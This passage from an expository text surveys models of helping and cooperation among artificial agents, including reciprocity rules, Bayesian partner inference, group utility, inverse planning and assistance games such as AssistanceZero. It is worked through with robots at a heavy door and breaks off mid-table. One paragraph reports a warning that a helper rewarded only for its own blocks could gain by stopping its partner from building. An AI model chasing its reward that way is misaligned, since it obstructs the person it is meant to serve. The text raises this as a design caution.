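The formula does not include the partner's benefit of 5. Sen accounts for it earlier, by having agents ask for help only when it saves them more than the helper loses. The size of the benefit also affects the agents' balances. Sen writes that these are equal and opposite, but by his definitions, holding the door would put the repair robot 3 minutes down and the delivery robot 5 minutes up, so the robots could disagree about how large a favour would settle the debt.

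Sen tested the rule on agents that deliver packets from a central depot along four routes, to addresses between one and three units away. An agent at the depot could ask another agent going the same way to take its packet. If both packets were going three units out, for example, taking the second packet added 3 to the carrier's cost and cut the other agent's by 6. Agents that always agreed to help had an average cost about a third lower than agents that worked alone, and agents using Sen's rule did almost as well.

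He then made 25 of 100 agents selfish, so that they asked for help but never gave it. The selfish agents did better than the reciprocating ones when there were few deliveries to make, but worse when there were many. Each reciprocating agent stops helping a selfish agent once the balance between them becomes too poor, so the selfish agent eventually has to deliver everything itself. The reciprocating agents can go on helping each other for as long as there are packets to deliver.

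Refusals did not affect the balance, which made the reciprocating agents easier to exploit. If a selfish agent refused to help a reciprocating agent and later asked it for help, the reciprocating agent would still treat it as a stranger. Sen suggests lowering the balance after each refusal. The reciprocating agents also did not warn each other, so a selfish agent could ask each of them for help in turn.

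In these tests, tit-for-tat agents had lower average costs than agents using Sen's rule, by less than 5%. But they shared the work much less equally, since a tit-for-tat agent keeps helping however much it is owed. Sen doubts that a group would tolerate this for long. His results depend on favours always saving more than they cost and on both sides agreeing about the cost.

### Inferring what kind of partner it is

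An account records what a partner has done but not why. If the repair robot is 3 minutes out of pocket, the delivery robot may be selfish, or it may simply not have had a chance to return the favour. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe an agent that tries to work out which it is. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is its own payoff plus a share of everyone else's:

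$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\,B_{ij}(U_j=U_i)$$

$R_i$ and $R_j$ are the payoffs of agents $i$ and $j$. $B_{ij}(U_j=U_i)$ is the probability agent $i$ assigns to agent $j$ having the same kind of utility function as agent $i$. This probability plays the same role as the weight $w$, so the helper holds the door if it is more than 60% confident that its partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator.

At first the helper is not confident enough to help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start the probability at 0.5 and divide the remaining 0.5 equally among the other types in the simulation. If these are a selfish type and an altruistic type, which values everyone's payoff as much as its own, each starts at 0.25. At 0.5, holding the door for a stranger is worth $0.5\times5-3=-0.5$, so the helper refuses.

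After each action it observes, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$B^{t}(U)\propto P(a^{t}\mid U)\,B^{t-1}(U)$$

The agent multiplies each type's previous probability by the probability that this type would have acted as observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the delivery robot spends 1 minute on something that saves the repair robot 3 minutes. A selfish robot would do this only by mistake. An altruist would do it, and so would a reciprocator that is still undecided about the repair robot, since $0.5\times3-1$ is positive. If we ignore mistakes, the probability that the delivery robot is a reciprocator rises to $0.5/0.75$, or about 67%. Holding the door is now worth about a third of a minute, so the repair robot does it.

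A refusal is harder to interpret because the delivery robot may be selfish, or it may be a reciprocator that thinks the repair robot is selfish. The repair robot therefore has to estimate what the delivery robot believes about it. Otherwise, two reciprocators could mistake each other's justified refusals for selfishness.

Sen had criticised earlier work for using the same game repeatedly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by generating a new decision each time, with random costs, benefits and numbers of options. In repeated encounters, their agent quickly recognised selfish partners but took longer to tell reciprocators from altruists, which usually act alike. The researchers also simulated evolution by letting types with higher payoffs become more common. Reciprocators made up more than half of the population over a range of game lengths and error rates. They also outcompeted simpler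 strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Unlike Sen's agents, which learn only from their own encounters, these agents can also make inferences from watching others interact, so they can learn about a partner before meeting it.

Oddly, this rule gives a helper less reason to be kind to a partner the more clearly that partner is kind to everyone. If the delivery robot keeps helping after the repair robot has clearly behaved selfishly, the repair robot will conclude that the delivery robot is an altruist, not a reciprocator, and the weight it gives to the delivery robot's welfare will fall towards zero. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept this and call their agent a "parochial cooperator". The agent also considers only the types it starts with. These would not include a robot that helps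 only robots from its own manufacturer, so the agent would have to classify such a robot as another type.

### Working towards a shared goal

So far, the two robots have had separate jobs. Now suppose that they have one together: the delivery robot is bringing a new terminal on its trolley and the repair robot will connect it. The Turin computer scientists Guido Boella, Rossana Damiano and Leonardo Lesmo defined cooperation in groups like this in *Cooperating to the Group's Utility* (1999). Their definition has four main parts:

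1. Each step of the shared plan has a member assigned to it, who intends to carry it out.
2. The members share a *group utility*, which weighs the value of the joint goal against the costs to all of them.
3. When a member plans its own step, it also considers the goals its partners have in carrying out theirs.
4. A member leaves the group when staying no longer pays.

A simple version of group utility for a plan $\pi$ is:

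$$G(\pi)=P(g\mid\pi)\,V(g)-\sum_i c_i(\pi)$$

Here $P(g\mid\pi)$ is the chance that the plan achieves the joint goal $g$, $V(g)$ is the value of that goal, and $c_i(\pi)$ is the cost to member $i$.

The third part requires only weak adoption. The repair robot holds the door because doing so lowers its own utility by 3 but raises its partner's by 5, so group utility rises by 2. If holding the door lowered its own utility by 6, the robot would drive on and would still be cooperating. The robot does not need a separate rule that members of a group must help each other.

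The same calculation explains why members share information. If the repair robot knows that the lift is out of order and that the delivery robot is heading for it, a 1-minute message might save a 4-minute detour. Sending it would then raise group utility by 3.

Or suppose the repair robot learns that someone has cancelled the order for the new terminal. The joint goal has lost its value, so the repair robot no longer benefits from staying in the group. The delivery robot does not know this and is about to push the trolley for another 20 minutes. Those minutes count towards group utility, so the repair robot does better to send a one-minute message before it leaves. In Cohen and Levesque's later theory of teamwork, members explicitly commit to letting each other know in such cases. The Turin definition is more flexible, because it allows the repair robot to skip the message if the delivery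 robot would find out within seconds anyway. But the repair robot might misjudge this, and its partner could not tell from the silence whether anything was wrong.

Group utility ignores how the burden is shared. Hogg and Jennings mention the same problem with social welfare functions in general. If the repair robot can always hold doors with the least effort, it will end up holding all of them, and group utility has no balance like Sen's to prevent this. The definition also barely covers robots outside the group, such as the one passing by in the original example.

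### When the helper is unsure of the partner's plan

The repair robot can calculate group utility only if it has some idea of what the delivery robot will do. The delivery robot might use a ramp on the other side of the building, and the repair robot could then hold the door for several minutes without anyone coming. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) address this problem in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*. They point out that group members often know only part of each other's plans and may not know whether their help will work, while helping always uses some resources.

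Their work builds on SharedPlans, a theory of group activity that Grosz developed with Sarit Kraus. In this theory, a *recipe* is a way of carrying out a task. The helper assigns probabilities to the recipes its partner may have chosen, in a form compact enough to calculate with. It then uses these probabilities to consider whether to help by telling the partner something relevant to its plan or by adding actions of its own.

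At the door, let $p$ be the probability that the delivery robot is coming this way. Holding the door raises the expected group utility if

$$5p-3>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>0.6$$

This is the same threshold as for the weight $w$, but it has a different meaning. A helper with $w=0.5$ refuses because it does not care enough about its partner's time, whereas one with $p=0.5$ may care about that time as much as its own but thinks it will probably be wasting its effort. The second helper could ask which way the delivery robot is going. Half the time the answer would lead to a gain of 2 minutes, so asking is worthwhile if it takes less than 1 minute of the group's time.

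The helper also has to account for less obvious downsides of helping. *Managing Helpful Behavior in Collaborative Activities of Heterogeneous Agent Groups*, a summary of Kamar's thesis, lists communication, interruptions, missed opportunities and the effort partners spend adapting their plans. If the delivery robot needs a minute to change its plan when it finds the door open, it gains only 4 minutes. The repair robot should then hold the door only if $p$ is above 0.75.

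Kamar and colleagues compared agents that used this decision-theoretic method with agents that followed axiomatic rules (fixed logical conditions for when to help). The decision-theoretic agents did better in every case. This favours calculating whether to help, as Boella, Damiano and Lesmo do, over treating help as a fixed duty. It does not show how much weight a helper should give to a stranger, because these agents were already working together.

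### Relational styles

All of these calculations need numbers for costs and benefits. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, use no such numbers to describe how an agent's goals change in response to another agent. They have in mind artificial companions and game characters, which would seem more human if they were sometimes stubborn or contrary. They take their rules from the Elementary Pragmatic Model, a psychiatric model developed for family therapy, and express them in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world.

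In one example, Barney and Fred are deciding what to do. Suppose Fred is the artificial agent, and therefore the helper, and Barney is the partner. Fred would like to watch a film or play cards. Barney suggests watching a film or having tea in the garden. The only other option is to go out.

Each option falls into one of four groups, depending on whether Fred wants it and whether Barney wants it. The model has a *coordinate* for each group, which is 1 if Fred still accepts options of that kind after the conversation and 0 if he does not. A *relational style* is a setting of all four coordinates. This table shows five of them:

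| Option | Fred wants it | Barney wants it | Coordinate | Sharer | Maintainer | Acceptor | Accepts both | Accepts neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go out | No | No | Antifunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tea | No | Yes | Acceptance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cards | Yes | No | Maintenance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Film | Yes | Yes | Sharing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As a sharer, Fred keeps only what he and Barney both want, so he settles on the film. As a maintainer he sticks to his original wishes, and as an acceptor he adopts Barney's. The last style explains how two people can each make two suggestions and end up doing something neither mentioned.

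With four coordinates there are $2^4=16$ styles. Some of the others are quite awkward. The "pseudoaltruist" (1100, reading down the column) accepts tea or going out. He seems to give way to Barney, but he also gives up the film, which they both wanted. The contrary style (1010) rejects everything Barney suggests, even the film that Fred had wanted.

If $\psi_1$ is Fred's original goal, $\psi_2$ is Barney's proposal and $u_1$ to $u_4$ are the coordinates from top to bottom, Fred's new goal is:

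$$
\begin{aligned}
&(u_1\wedge\neg\psi_1\wedge\neg\psi_2)\;\vee\;(u_2\wedge\neg\psi_1\wedge\psi_2)\;\vee\\
&(u_3\wedge\psi_1\wedge\neg\psi_2)\;\vee\;(u_4\wedge\psi_1\wedge\psi_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

The example works best if they have time for only one activity. Otherwise, playing cards and then having tea would also satisfy both Fred's goal and Barney's.

De Giacomo and Lespérance place the new goal in a list ordered by priority. Goals on this list can conflict, but the agent commits only to those that are possible as far as it knows and consistent with the more important goals it has already chosen. The new goal has the same priority as the old one and still serves the more general goal of doing some activity, which is compatible with Barney's proposal. Fred can therefore reject every suggestion without giving up on spending time with Barney.

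They prove that, whatever the style, the new goal is added to Fred's list. It becomes an intention if it is consistent with his higher-priority intentions and the more general goal is itself one of them. So even an acceptor may adopt a goal without committing to it. For example, if Fred has a more important intention to stay indoors, he can adopt Barney's wish for tea in the garden without intending to have it there.

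De Giacomo and Lespérance cite experiments suggesting that people use all sixteen styles but most often act as maintainers or sharers. They propose that artificial agents could vary their styles in similar proportions. They note that nobody had yet studied how often people switch styles.

These rules do not determine which style an agent should choose in a particular situation. For the repair robot, that choice largely settles whether it helps. A maintainer drives on, while an acceptor takes up the goal of holding the door, whether this takes 3 minutes or 300. A designer could have the robot act as an acceptor only when the partner's weighted gain exceeds the robot's own loss, but the robot would then still need numbers for both.

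## Adopting a goal that has to be inferred

The delivery robot at the heavy door asked for help, so the repair robot knew its goal and only had to decide whether to help. Often, though, the partner doesn't ask, so the helper has to infer the goal from the partner's actions and may have to act before it is sure.

### From actions back to goals

A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that lead to it. *Inverse planning* goes the other way. The helper assumes that the partner acts roughly rationally, works out how likely the partner's actions would be under each possible goal, and updates the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule. If the partner has taken actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ in situations $s_1,\dots,s_t$, the probability of goal $g$ is:

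$$P(g\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}P(a_k\mid s_k,g),\qquad P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

$P(g)$ is the probability the helper assigns to goal $g$ before the partner acts. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value, for a partner with goal $g$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The parameter $\beta$ is how rational the helper expects the partner to be. At $\beta=0$, the partner acts at random, so its actions give no information about its goal. When $\beta$ is large, the partner almost always takes the best action for its goal.

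Suppose the delivery robot's radio has failed. The robot is pushing its trolley along the corridor, either to the laboratory behind the heavy door or to the storeroom further on, and the repair robot thinks these are equally likely. Opening the door saves the two robots 5 minutes in total if the delivery robot is going to the laboratory. If it is going to the storeroom, the open door blocks the corridor and loses them 10 minutes. Waiting has a value of 0. The expected saving from opening the door is $0.5\times5-0.5\times10=-2.5$ minutes, so the repair robot waits.

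The delivery robot then steers towards the door. It would be four times as likely to do this on its way to the laboratory as on its way to the storeroom. The odds change from 1:1 to 4:1, which gives the laboratory a probability of 0.8. Opening the door is now worth $0.8\times5-0.2\times10=2$, so the helper opens it. In general, if $p$ is the probability of the laboratory, the helper should act when

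$$5p-10(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{10}{15}=\frac{2}{3}$$

This threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If opening the wrong door wasted only 1 minute, a probability above one sixth would be enough.

While it waits, the helper has weakly adopted two goals, although the partner has only one of them. By waiting, the helper may also learn which one, much as it would by asking the partner about its route, as long as the door is still worth opening afterwards.

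### Caring about an inferred goal

Inverse planning gives the helper a probability for each goal but no reason to serve any of them. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, supply the reason by making the helper's reward a multiple of the partner's expected reward. With $x$ for the helper and $y$ for the partner, the helper's reward is:

$$R_x(s,a_x)=\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{a_y}\big[R_y(s,a_y)\big]-c(s,a_x)$$

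Here $c$ is the cost of the helper's action and $\rho$ is how much the helper cares about the partner. This is the earlier rule $wb-c$, except that the helper now calculates the benefit from its model of what the partner wants and will do. The weight $\rho$ can also be negative, in which case the agent does best by hindering the partner.

Ullman and colleagues built this model to explain how people recognise helping and hindering when they watch others. An onlooker has to infer both agents' goals at once, because what counts as help depends on what the partner wants. The researchers showed 20 adults short animations of a small and a large agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these objects. The large agent wanted to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. It could help or hinder by, for example, pushing the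 small agent or moving a boulder. There were 24 scenarios, each shown at four lengths, and after each animation the participants chose which of the four goals the large agent had.

The researchers compared the participants' answers with the predictions of inverse planning and of a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. Overall, the two models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. The cue model was slightly better at identifying when the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, but it often could not distinguish helping from hindering, since pushing looks much the same in both. For these social goals, its correlation with people's judgements was 0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning. It also did badly when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with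 one.

After the complete animations, people and the inverse-planning model agreed on the most likely goal in 23 of 24 scenarios, though they sometimes disagreed earlier. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one when the small one was already very close to the flower. People took this as clearly helping. The model did not, because the small agent hardly needed the push and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, which an agent with this reward would not do.

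In this model, the large agent has either a goal of its own or a social goal. The repair robot has both, since it still wants to finish its repair by noon. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, combine the two kinds of goal in one reward function. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. In simplified notation, a social MDP uses a reward like this:

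$$R_x(s,a_x)=r_x(s)+\rho\,\widehat{R}_y(s)-c(s,a_x)$$

The term $r_x$ covers the helper's own physical goal, and $\widehat{R}_y$ is its estimate of the partner's reward. The repair robot can weigh its repair against the trolley without choosing a single role. The partner's reward may include the helper's, so an agent may want to help its partner help it. The calculation stops at a fixed depth to keep this nesting from continuing forever.

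### An assistant with no other work

Unlike the repair robot, an assistant has no task of its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes its problem as a *hidden-goal MDP*. The helper sees the state of the world and everything the partner does, but not the partner's goal. The two take turns, and the helper may pass. All rewards are defined from the partner's point of view, so the helper tries to make the partner's task as easy as possible.

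Finding the best behaviour in such a model is extremely hard in general, even when every action has a certain outcome. Fern and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. For each action $a$ open to the helper, they calculate how good it would be under each goal and average the results:

$$H(s,a)=\sum_{g}P(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the current probability of the goal, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of the helper's action $a$ if the goal is $g$, including what the partner would do afterwards. The helper used the same rule to decide whether to open the heavy door. The shortcut makes the helper pass when the goal is too unclear, but it leaves out the value of learning more about the goal, so a helper that used only this rule would never ask a question if asking took time or effort.

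The helper doesn't yet know how a new user behaves. Fern and colleagues have it start by assuming the roughly rational behaviour in the formula above, treated as a number of actions it has already seen, and then add the user's real actions to the count. Suppose the helper starts with the equivalent of ten actions, eight of them towards the door. If it then sees ten real actions, four of them towards the door, its estimate of how often the user moves towards the door falls from 80% to 12 out of 20, or 60%.

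They also prove a limit on the number of wrong offers when the partner can ignore a bad offer without losing anything. At each turn, the helper offers the action most likely to suit the partner's goal, given the goals still possible. Each time the partner turns down an offer and does something else, the total probability of the goals still possible falls by at least half. With eight equally likely goals, the helper can therefore make at most three wrong offers. The limit does not apply to the heavy door, where a wrong guess blocks the corridor.

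Fern and colleagues tested their assistants with 12 computer science students. In one game, the students had to fetch wood, food or gold from a grid of 49 rooms, opening a door at every step, while the assistant tried to open the right door for them. With two versions of the assistant, the students needed 51% and 55% fewer actions than the best possible solution without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

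In the second game, which was about cooking, a version of the assistant that waited until it was nearly sure of the recipe saved 54% of the actions, and one that acted with less certainty saved 64%. Acting early was less risky here than at the heavy door, since users could put a wrong ingredient back on the shelf. The designers did not let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

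A third test used 810 recorded requests to open or save files, with a simulated user. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions if the user ignored them. The user needed an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 with an existing program. Part of the improvement came from considering every folder, including ones the user had never opened, and part from the revisions.

### Partners who teach

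The partner in a hidden-goal MDP is unaware of the helper and acts as it would alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the partner a second player who can take the helper into account. In this model, now usually called an *assistance game*, both players receive the same reward $R(s,a_x,a_y;\theta)$, where $\theta$ describes what the partner wants. The partner knows $\theta$, but the helper has only a probability for each possible value.

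The helper's sole objective is to maximise the partner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that this differs from taking the partner's reward function as its own. A robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. For the same reason, Castelfranchi changed his definition of adoption to exclude imitation.

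In an assistance game, the helper does not decide whether to help. It has no task of its own, so it corresponds to the selfless attitude in Hogg and Jennings's experiments. The designer chose the helper's goal, so Castelfranchi would not call this adoption. The design suits a household assistant but not two robots with separate jobs.

Sharing a reward gives the partner a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, then working alone she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00.

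But if she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone learns only that she values a paperclip at less than 0.5. If it considered every value equally likely at the start, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 in her own work but gains her 4.1 from the robot's.

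So a helper that uses ordinary inverse planning assumes its partner is just collecting as much reward as it can, yet gives that partner a reason to act more informatively. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which one program steered a robot across a grid and another tried to infer which places were valuable. They compared a demonstrator that only maximised its reward with one that also tried to be informative. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the informative demonstrations led to better behaviour afterwards. In one run, the reward-maximising demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, while the informative one visited both good places. The results show that teaching helps, but because both sides were programs, they don't show that people teach this way.

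The ideal solution also requires the two players to agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible" in reality. Two papers from July 2026 are about this relationship. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, and the robot sees the person's action before it chooses its own. The person's best action depends on both what she wants and what the robot believes. For instance, if the robot already thinks she wants staples, she has less reason to put effort into showing that she does.

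*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers players that meet repeatedly and each learn their own side of the game. It gives an efficient algorithm for each player and measures the algorithms by *assistance regret*, which is how far the players' total reward falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. With these algorithms, the players do not need to agree beforehand. However, one of the algorithms is for the human, and people may not learn the way it prescribes.

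When an agent learns goals from several people, they may mislead it instead of teaching it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that watches several people choose among options and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person with a mild preference may gain by acting as if it were strong. But to do so she has to choose options she likes less, and Fickinger and colleagues study how far this discourages her.

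### An assistance game with very many goals

Before 2025, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$. The partner has to build a house in Minecraft from a blueprint that the helper cannot see. Both can place and break blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. A correct action earns a reward of 1, and an incorrect one a penalty of 1. The helper can dig out the foundation with little knowledge of the plan, but needs to know much more of it to add the final decorations.

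Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly according to the reward it receives. The helper trained this way contributed almost nothing. They think this is because an untrained helper places most blocks wrongly, so it first learns not to build. In terms of the worked example, it never passed the threshold for acting.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The helper's network has four outputs:

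1. a suggestion for its next action,
2. an estimate of how much reward is still to come,
3. the probability of each type of block at every place in the finished house,
4. the probability of each possible next action by the partner.

The search uses the third output to estimate the reward for an action and the fourth to estimate how the partner will continue. With a simulated partner that imitated human players, the helper built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO version, and reduced the number of actions the partner took from 200 to 158.

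Laidlaw and colleagues compared this approach with two that resemble how companies train other AI assistants. One helper learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint. The other started with the same training, then learned to imitate a human assistant. The simulated partner here was a different one, which needed more actions and completed more of each house. Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitating helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player.

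| Helper | Actions by the simulated partner | Share of the house built by the helper | People's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% | – |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

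The imitating helper was a rather weak comparison, since its examples of human assistance came from only nine building sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, because it was hard to apply here. Mistakes in this game are also easy to undo, since anyone can break a misplaced block. A helper that is right two times out of three is useful in Minecraft, but at the heavy door its mistakes would cancel out its benefits.

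### When the partner is less rational than the helper thinks

The likelihoods in inverse planning depend on $\beta$, whose value the helper usually has to assume. Suppose the delivery robot can only move towards the door or past it, and that for either goal the wrong move is worse than the right one by the same amount, $\Delta$. Seeing the robot move towards the door then multiplies the helper's odds in favour of the laboratory by $\exp(\beta\Delta)$. Doubling $\beta$ squares this factor.

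For example, an erratic partner may be only 1.5 times as likely to turn towards the door when it wants the laboratory. The correct probability is then 0.6, and opening the door is worth $-1$. A helper that assumes twice the true $\beta$ will use a factor of 2.25 and estimate the probability at 0.69. That is just above the threshold, so the helper opens the door.

Underestimating the partner's rationality causes the opposite error. If the true factor is 4 and the helper assumes half the true $\beta$, it uses a factor of 2 and gets a probability of exactly two thirds, which gives it no reason to act. Assuming perfect rationality is more dangerous, because one mistake by the partner then reduces the probability of the partner's real goal to zero, and no later action can raise it.

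Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in their simulation and found that the helper did best when it expected a moderately rational partner. A helper that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected a perfectly rational partner, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that would have led to the same route, however hard the partner tried to show the difference.

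Laidlaw and colleagues compared such assumptions with how people build in Minecraft. Two of their simulated partners, trained only to maximise reward, completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people, and were by far the worst at predicting people's actions. Partners that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly, because small errors added up. Combining imitation with planning gave the best overall results. These partners built at about the human rate, and the helpers trained with them worked best when paired with other simulated partners, while those trained with the reward maximisers did worst.

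People do not have to be nearly perfect for inverse planning to be useful. In the game with the doors, Fern and colleagues' assistant still saved users about half of their actions when they took a roundabout route. An incomplete list of possible goals can cause more trouble. Fern and colleagues assume that the helper has the complete list and note that it is not clear how to learn it from observation. If the delivery robot is going to a charging point that the repair robot has not considered, the repair robot will still treat every move as evidence for the laboratory or the storeroom.

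### When help changes the evidence

After the helper has opened the door, the delivery robot may go through it even if it wants the storeroom, perhaps because there is a longer way round through the laboratory. If the helper still thinks this move is four times as likely when the robot wants the laboratory as when it wants the storeroom, it will raise its probability for the laboratory from 0.8 to about 0.94. But if the robot would now take the open door whatever its goal, the move is no evidence of which goal it has, and the probability should stay at 0.8. A helper that ignores its own influence can therefore become more and more certain of a guess because its partner is adapting to the open door.

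To avoid this, the helper has to estimate how likely the partner's move was, given what the helper had just done. Fern and colleagues' model can partly do this, because the partner's behaviour can depend on which door is open. They noticed that some users took the same route whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible, so the same help changed the evidence from some users but not others. But the model does not include a partner that goes through the door to tell the helper something.

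A helper may also learn more by starting to build than by watching, if mistakes do little harm. The person had not commented on the wall's height before the helper built it too high, but then broke one block.

How a designer rewards the helper affects the kind of influence it seeks. When PPO failed in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the helper only for its own correct blocks. The helper then built slightly more, but they warn that such a helper could benefit from stopping its partner from building, so that it could place the blocks itself. At the heavy door, a helper that earned points for every door it opened would have a similar reason to keep the delivery robot away from the handle.

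## Planning with the other agent's predicted reaction

Once a helper has some idea of what its partner wants, it can judge each of its own plans by the state it expects after the partner reacts. This is *anticipatory planning*, and it lets a program carry out the four steps outlined earlier.

The planner described here comes from the Turin group that defined cooperation by group utility. *Social Goals in Conversational Cooperation* (Boella, Damiano and Lesmo, 2000) applied the idea to dialogue, and *Obligations and Cooperation* (Boella, 2003) applied it to norms and teamwork.

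### The planner underneath

An anticipatory planner runs an ordinary planner for the helper, then runs it again for an imagined partner. The ordinary planner compares abstract plans by their intervals of expected utility. Peter Haddawy and his colleagues developed this type of planner, known as DRIPS (decision-theoretic refinement planning system), in the 1990s.

In *A Replanning Algorithm for a Reactive Agent Architecture*, Boella and Damiano explain how such a planner fills in the details of an abstract plan. Its library arranges actions in two hierarchies. One breaks a complex action into a sequence, so that "deliver the parcel" becomes "take the lift, cross the upper floor and hand the parcel over". The other groups alternatives, so that "cross the upper floor" covers both the main corridor and the back corridor. The planner replaces complex actions with their steps and abstract actions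 with each of their alternatives, until only actions the robot can carry out directly remain. After each replacement, it works out where the plan would lead from the present state and recalculates the interval.

Suppose a delivery is worth 8 by the main corridor and 7 by the back corridor. Until the planner chooses a corridor, the plan's value is an interval from 7 to 8. If handing the parcel to the building's mail service is worth between 3 and 4, the planner can drop, or "prune", the mail plan without finding out when the mail goes.

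The planner's utility function combines several factors, so it can give credit for reaching part of a goal and subtract for time or battery power used. Boella and Damiano also describe each action's effects both when its preconditions hold and when they do not. For example, "carry the parcel into the laboratory" has one result if the laboratory is open and another if it is locked. A helper needs both descriptions when its partner is about to try something that will not work.

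### From the helper's plan to the partner's reply

The anticipatory planner goes through six steps:

1. It expands the helper's plans, including some that serve the partner's goal and some that leave it out.
2. It works out the possible outcomes of each plan and describes each outcome as the partner would see it.
3. From each description, it simulates the partner's planning, using the partner's goals and the actions open to the partner.
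4. It selects the reply with the highest utility for the partner.
5. It returns to the helper's own beliefs and works out what would happen if the partner replied in this way.
6. It scores the result by the helper's utility and chooses the plan with the highest score.

Steps 2 to 4 use the partner model, while steps 5 and 6 use the helper's own beliefs and preferences. The planner needs both sets of beliefs. Suppose the helper knows that the laboratory is locked and the partner does not. The partner will set off for the laboratory and fail to get in. A planner that used only the helper's beliefs would predict that the partner stays away, and one that used only the partner's beliefs would predict that the partner gets in.

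When every action has a certain result, the whole procedure is one choice nested inside another. With $x$ for the helper and $y$ for the partner:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi^{*}&=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_x}\;U_x\big(R_x(\pi,\rho^{*}(\pi))\big)\\
\rho^{*}(\pi)&=\arg\max_{\rho\in\Pi_y(\pi)}\;U_y\big(R_y(\pi,\rho)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan for the helper and $\rho$ is a reply by the partner. $R_x(\pi,\rho)$ is the state the helper expects after both, and $R_y(\pi,\rho)$ is the state the partner expects, according to the partner model. The set of possible replies, $\Pi_y(\pi)$, depends on the helper's plan. For example, the partner has more options if the plan leaves a door open than if it leaves it shut. The planner has to solve the second line for each plan before it can evaluate that plan in the first line.

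In the Turin definition of cooperation, group members also predict what the others will do, but they score the result by group utility.

### A parcel and a heavy door

Suppose the repair robot now has a parcel to deliver to a laboratory upstairs, and the delivery robot is again stuck at the heavy door with its trolley. Delivering the parcel has a net value of 8 for the repair robot. Opening the door for the delivery robot first reduces that by 3, to 5.

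The partner's route through the door goes past the laboratory, so the partner could carry the parcel onward. This would save the helper 4, and it works nine times out of ten. The tenth time, the laboratory is locked and the partner has no key, so the helper has to make the delivery itself, which still leaves it with 5. If the helper ignores the partner, the partner can take the lift, and the helper loses 2 by waiting for the lift.

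To predict the reply, the helper also needs the partner's utilities. Say that the partner gets credit for every parcel it delivers. Carrying this one is worth 7.5 to it if the laboratory is open and 2.5 if it is locked, so the average is $0.9\times7.5+0.1\times2.5=7$. The possible combinations are:

| Helper's plan | Partner's reply | Value to the partner | Value to the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
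| Open the door | Carry the parcel onward | 7 | 8.6 |
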